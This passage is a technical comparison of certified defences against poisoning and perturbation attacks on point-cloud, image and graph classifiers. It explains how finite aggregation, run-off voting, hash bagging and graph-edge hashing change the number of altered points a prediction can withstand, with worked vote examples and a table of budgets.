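The paper gives an example with pictures of animals. Three of six voters predict cat, and dog, deer and bird get one vote each. Under disjoint hashing, one poisoned training example can switch a vote from cat to dog and produce a tie at two votes each. With d = 2, there are twelve voters and each piece goes to two of them. Six voters predict cat and two predict dog, and in this example no two voters that share a piece both predict cat. One poisoned example can therefore remove at most one cat vote while adding two dog votes, so cat still wins by five to four.

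The certificate generalizes this. For a rival label l, a piece's damage score is the most that changing the piece could reduce the winner's lead over l. Each subset that contains the piece adds 2 to the score if it voted for the winner, 1 if it voted for a third label, and 0 if it voted for l. The prediction is safe against r added or deleted points if, for every l, the r largest scores sum to no more than the winner's lead over l after the tie correction. A modified point counts as two changes.

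No score can exceed 2d, so for the same vote shares the budget is never lower than PointCert's. It is higher only if the attacker runs out of pieces whose d subsets all voted for the winner. For the chair with d = 4, if votes are scattered at random, about 655 of the 1,600 pieces (41%) qualify. An attacker needs only 140 of them to force a tie, so the budget is still 140. With d = 16, about 180 pieces qualify and the budget is still 140. With d = 32, only about ten qualify and the budget rises to 143.

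The desk gains more because fewer of its subsets vote for desk. Its budget stays at 30 added points with d = 4, then rises to 35 with d = 16 and 38 with d = 32. If d could grow without limit, every piece would have a nearly average score, and the budgets would approach 52 for the desk and 164 for the chair.

The published gains on training data are of similar size. Certified accuracy rose by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on the traffic signs, with almost no change in clean accuracy. With 50 disjoint subsets and d = 32, the budget grew for 38% of CIFAR-10 images, by an average of 1.2 training images.

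Hammoudeh and Lowd applied finite aggregation to image pixels, a setting closer to attacks on the points of a cloud. With 25 disjoint random groups of CIFAR10 pixels, certified accuracy at eight changed pixels was 42.5%, and spreading each piece over 40 voters raised it to 45.8%. At twelve changed pixels, spreading the pieces lowered it from 14.2% to 12.7%. They suggest that the certificate for overlapping groups becomes looser as the budget grows because it adds up the damage from each piece as if no two pieces shared a voter. With 115 groups, an image has too few pixels for much reuse, and the gain was at most 0.6 percentage points.

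When applied to training data, finite aggregation takes longer to train than disjoint subsets because it needs d times as many networks. Rezaei and colleagues report about 47 hours of training for finite aggregation with d = 16 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3 hours for disjoint subsets. A point cloud defence could still train one shared network, so it would need extra computation only when classifying a cloud. With d = 32, each cloud would require 12,800 passes instead of 400.

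### The budgets side by side

The table assumes exact vote counts for the hashed methods and randomly scattered votes for finite aggregation. The run-off figures use the proportional splits described above. PointGuard's figures are approximate. They allow for sampling error at its default settings of 10,000 votes and α = 0.0001, again with k = 25.

| Rule | Passes per cloud | Chair, added points | Chair, modified points | Desk, added points | Desk, modified points |
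|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCert's simple vote | 400 | 140 | 70 | 30 | 15 |
| Run-off | 400 | 156 | 78 | 46 | 23 |
| Hash bagging, 25 functions | 10,000 | 140 | 70 | 30 | 15 |
| Finite aggregation, d = 32 | 12,800 | 143 | 71 | 38 | 19 |
| PointGuard | 10,000 | 206 | 160 | 41 | 22 |

The run-off is the most promising change because it needs no extra passes or retraining. On the desk, it roughly matches PointGuard, whose sampling error reduces the desk's 15-point margin by more than a quarter. A run-off could help PointGuard there too, so this comparison doesn't show which way of forming subsets is better.

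None of the changes matches PointGuard's 206 added points on the chair. Even finite aggregation can certify at most 164. In all three methods, a hashed subset that gains or loses a point can still switch its vote to the strongest rival class, and modifying a point can still affect twice as many subsets as adding or deleting one.

### Hashing the edges of a graph

GNNCert, which applies the hashed vote to graphs, avoids that double penalty by hashing each node's permanent number. Li and Wang point out that its guarantee covers changes to edges or to features, but not both in the same attack.

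*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends the idea to training graphs and to attacks that combine different kinds of change. One of its methods joins the numbers of an edge's two end nodes into a string and hashes it to assign the edge to exactly one subgraph, so changing one edge can alter only one vote. But a node's edges are scattered over the subgraphs, so an attacker who inserts a node with 30 edges could alter up to 30 votes. The impact factor is therefore not a constant like PointCert's 1 or 2, and the certificate has to limit the number of edges as well as nodes.

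This wouldn't help with point clouds, whose points have no permanent numbers or built-in edges. A program could link each point to its nearest neighbours and hash those links, but a single added point would then add new links and also remove some of the links between points that the attacker never touched.
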